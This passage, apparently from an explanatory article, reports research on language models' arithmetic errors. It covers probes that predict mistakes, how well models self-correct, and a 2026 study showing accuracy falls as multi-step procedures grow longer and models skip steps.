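They then trained probes to detect whether the model was about to make an error. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on bare sums, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, the probes were also right about 85% of the time on additions inside written solutions to word problems. This supports the idea that the model carries out each written addition in much the same way as a sum on its own. It may therefore make the same errors in its written steps as when it writes only an answer.

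The detectors flagged 200 of 685 written steps, and 178 of those were wrong. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, it corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. So knowing where an error is doesn't help much if the model repeats the same calculation. The model can correct an altered carry, however, by calculating normally.

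### Long procedures

A model could also handle each line well but fail to complete the procedure. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two numbers and a list of operations to perform on them. Here is one of their procedures, with starting numbers $S_1 = 6$ and $S_2 = 2$.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $S_3 = S_1 + S_2$ | 8 |
| 2 | $S_4 = S_3 - S_2$ | 6 |
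| 3 | $S_5 = S_4 / S_2$ | 3 |
| 4 | $S_6 = S_5 \times S_3$ | 24 |
| 5 | $S_7 = S_6 - S_4$ | 18 |

Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with five steps to 20% on those with 95. It also fell by 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones.

A constant risk of error at each step doesn't explain these averages. A model that completed five steps correctly 63% of the time would complete 95 steps only about 0.02% of the time. The averages combine very different models, including some that failed even on short procedures and others that did much better on long ones.

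Many failures involved missing answers or missing steps rather than wrong sums. The share of responses with no usable answer rose by about 25 percentage points as the procedure grew from five to 95 steps, which could account for more than half the fall in accuracy. Models also wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of responses with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave an answer near the beginning of its response, without writing the intermediate steps.

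The paper's summary lists self-correction after a wrong first answer as a common feature of failures, but the results show that successful correction was very rare. Counting a response as correct if any of its answers was right raised accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

Some of the difficulty came from the numbers themselves. Models did about 35 points better on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division, where results could exceed $10^{190}$. Panda and colleagues didn't test closed commercial models, so their reported accuracies are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

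The same failures could occur in a long addition. A model might carry correctly through the rightmost 30 columns of a 50-digit sum, then skip the remaining columns and guess the leading digits. Its written steps would accurately explain only the digits on the right. To check whether a model carried out the algorithm it wrote, you therefore have to compare each digit of the answer with the line that should have produced it.
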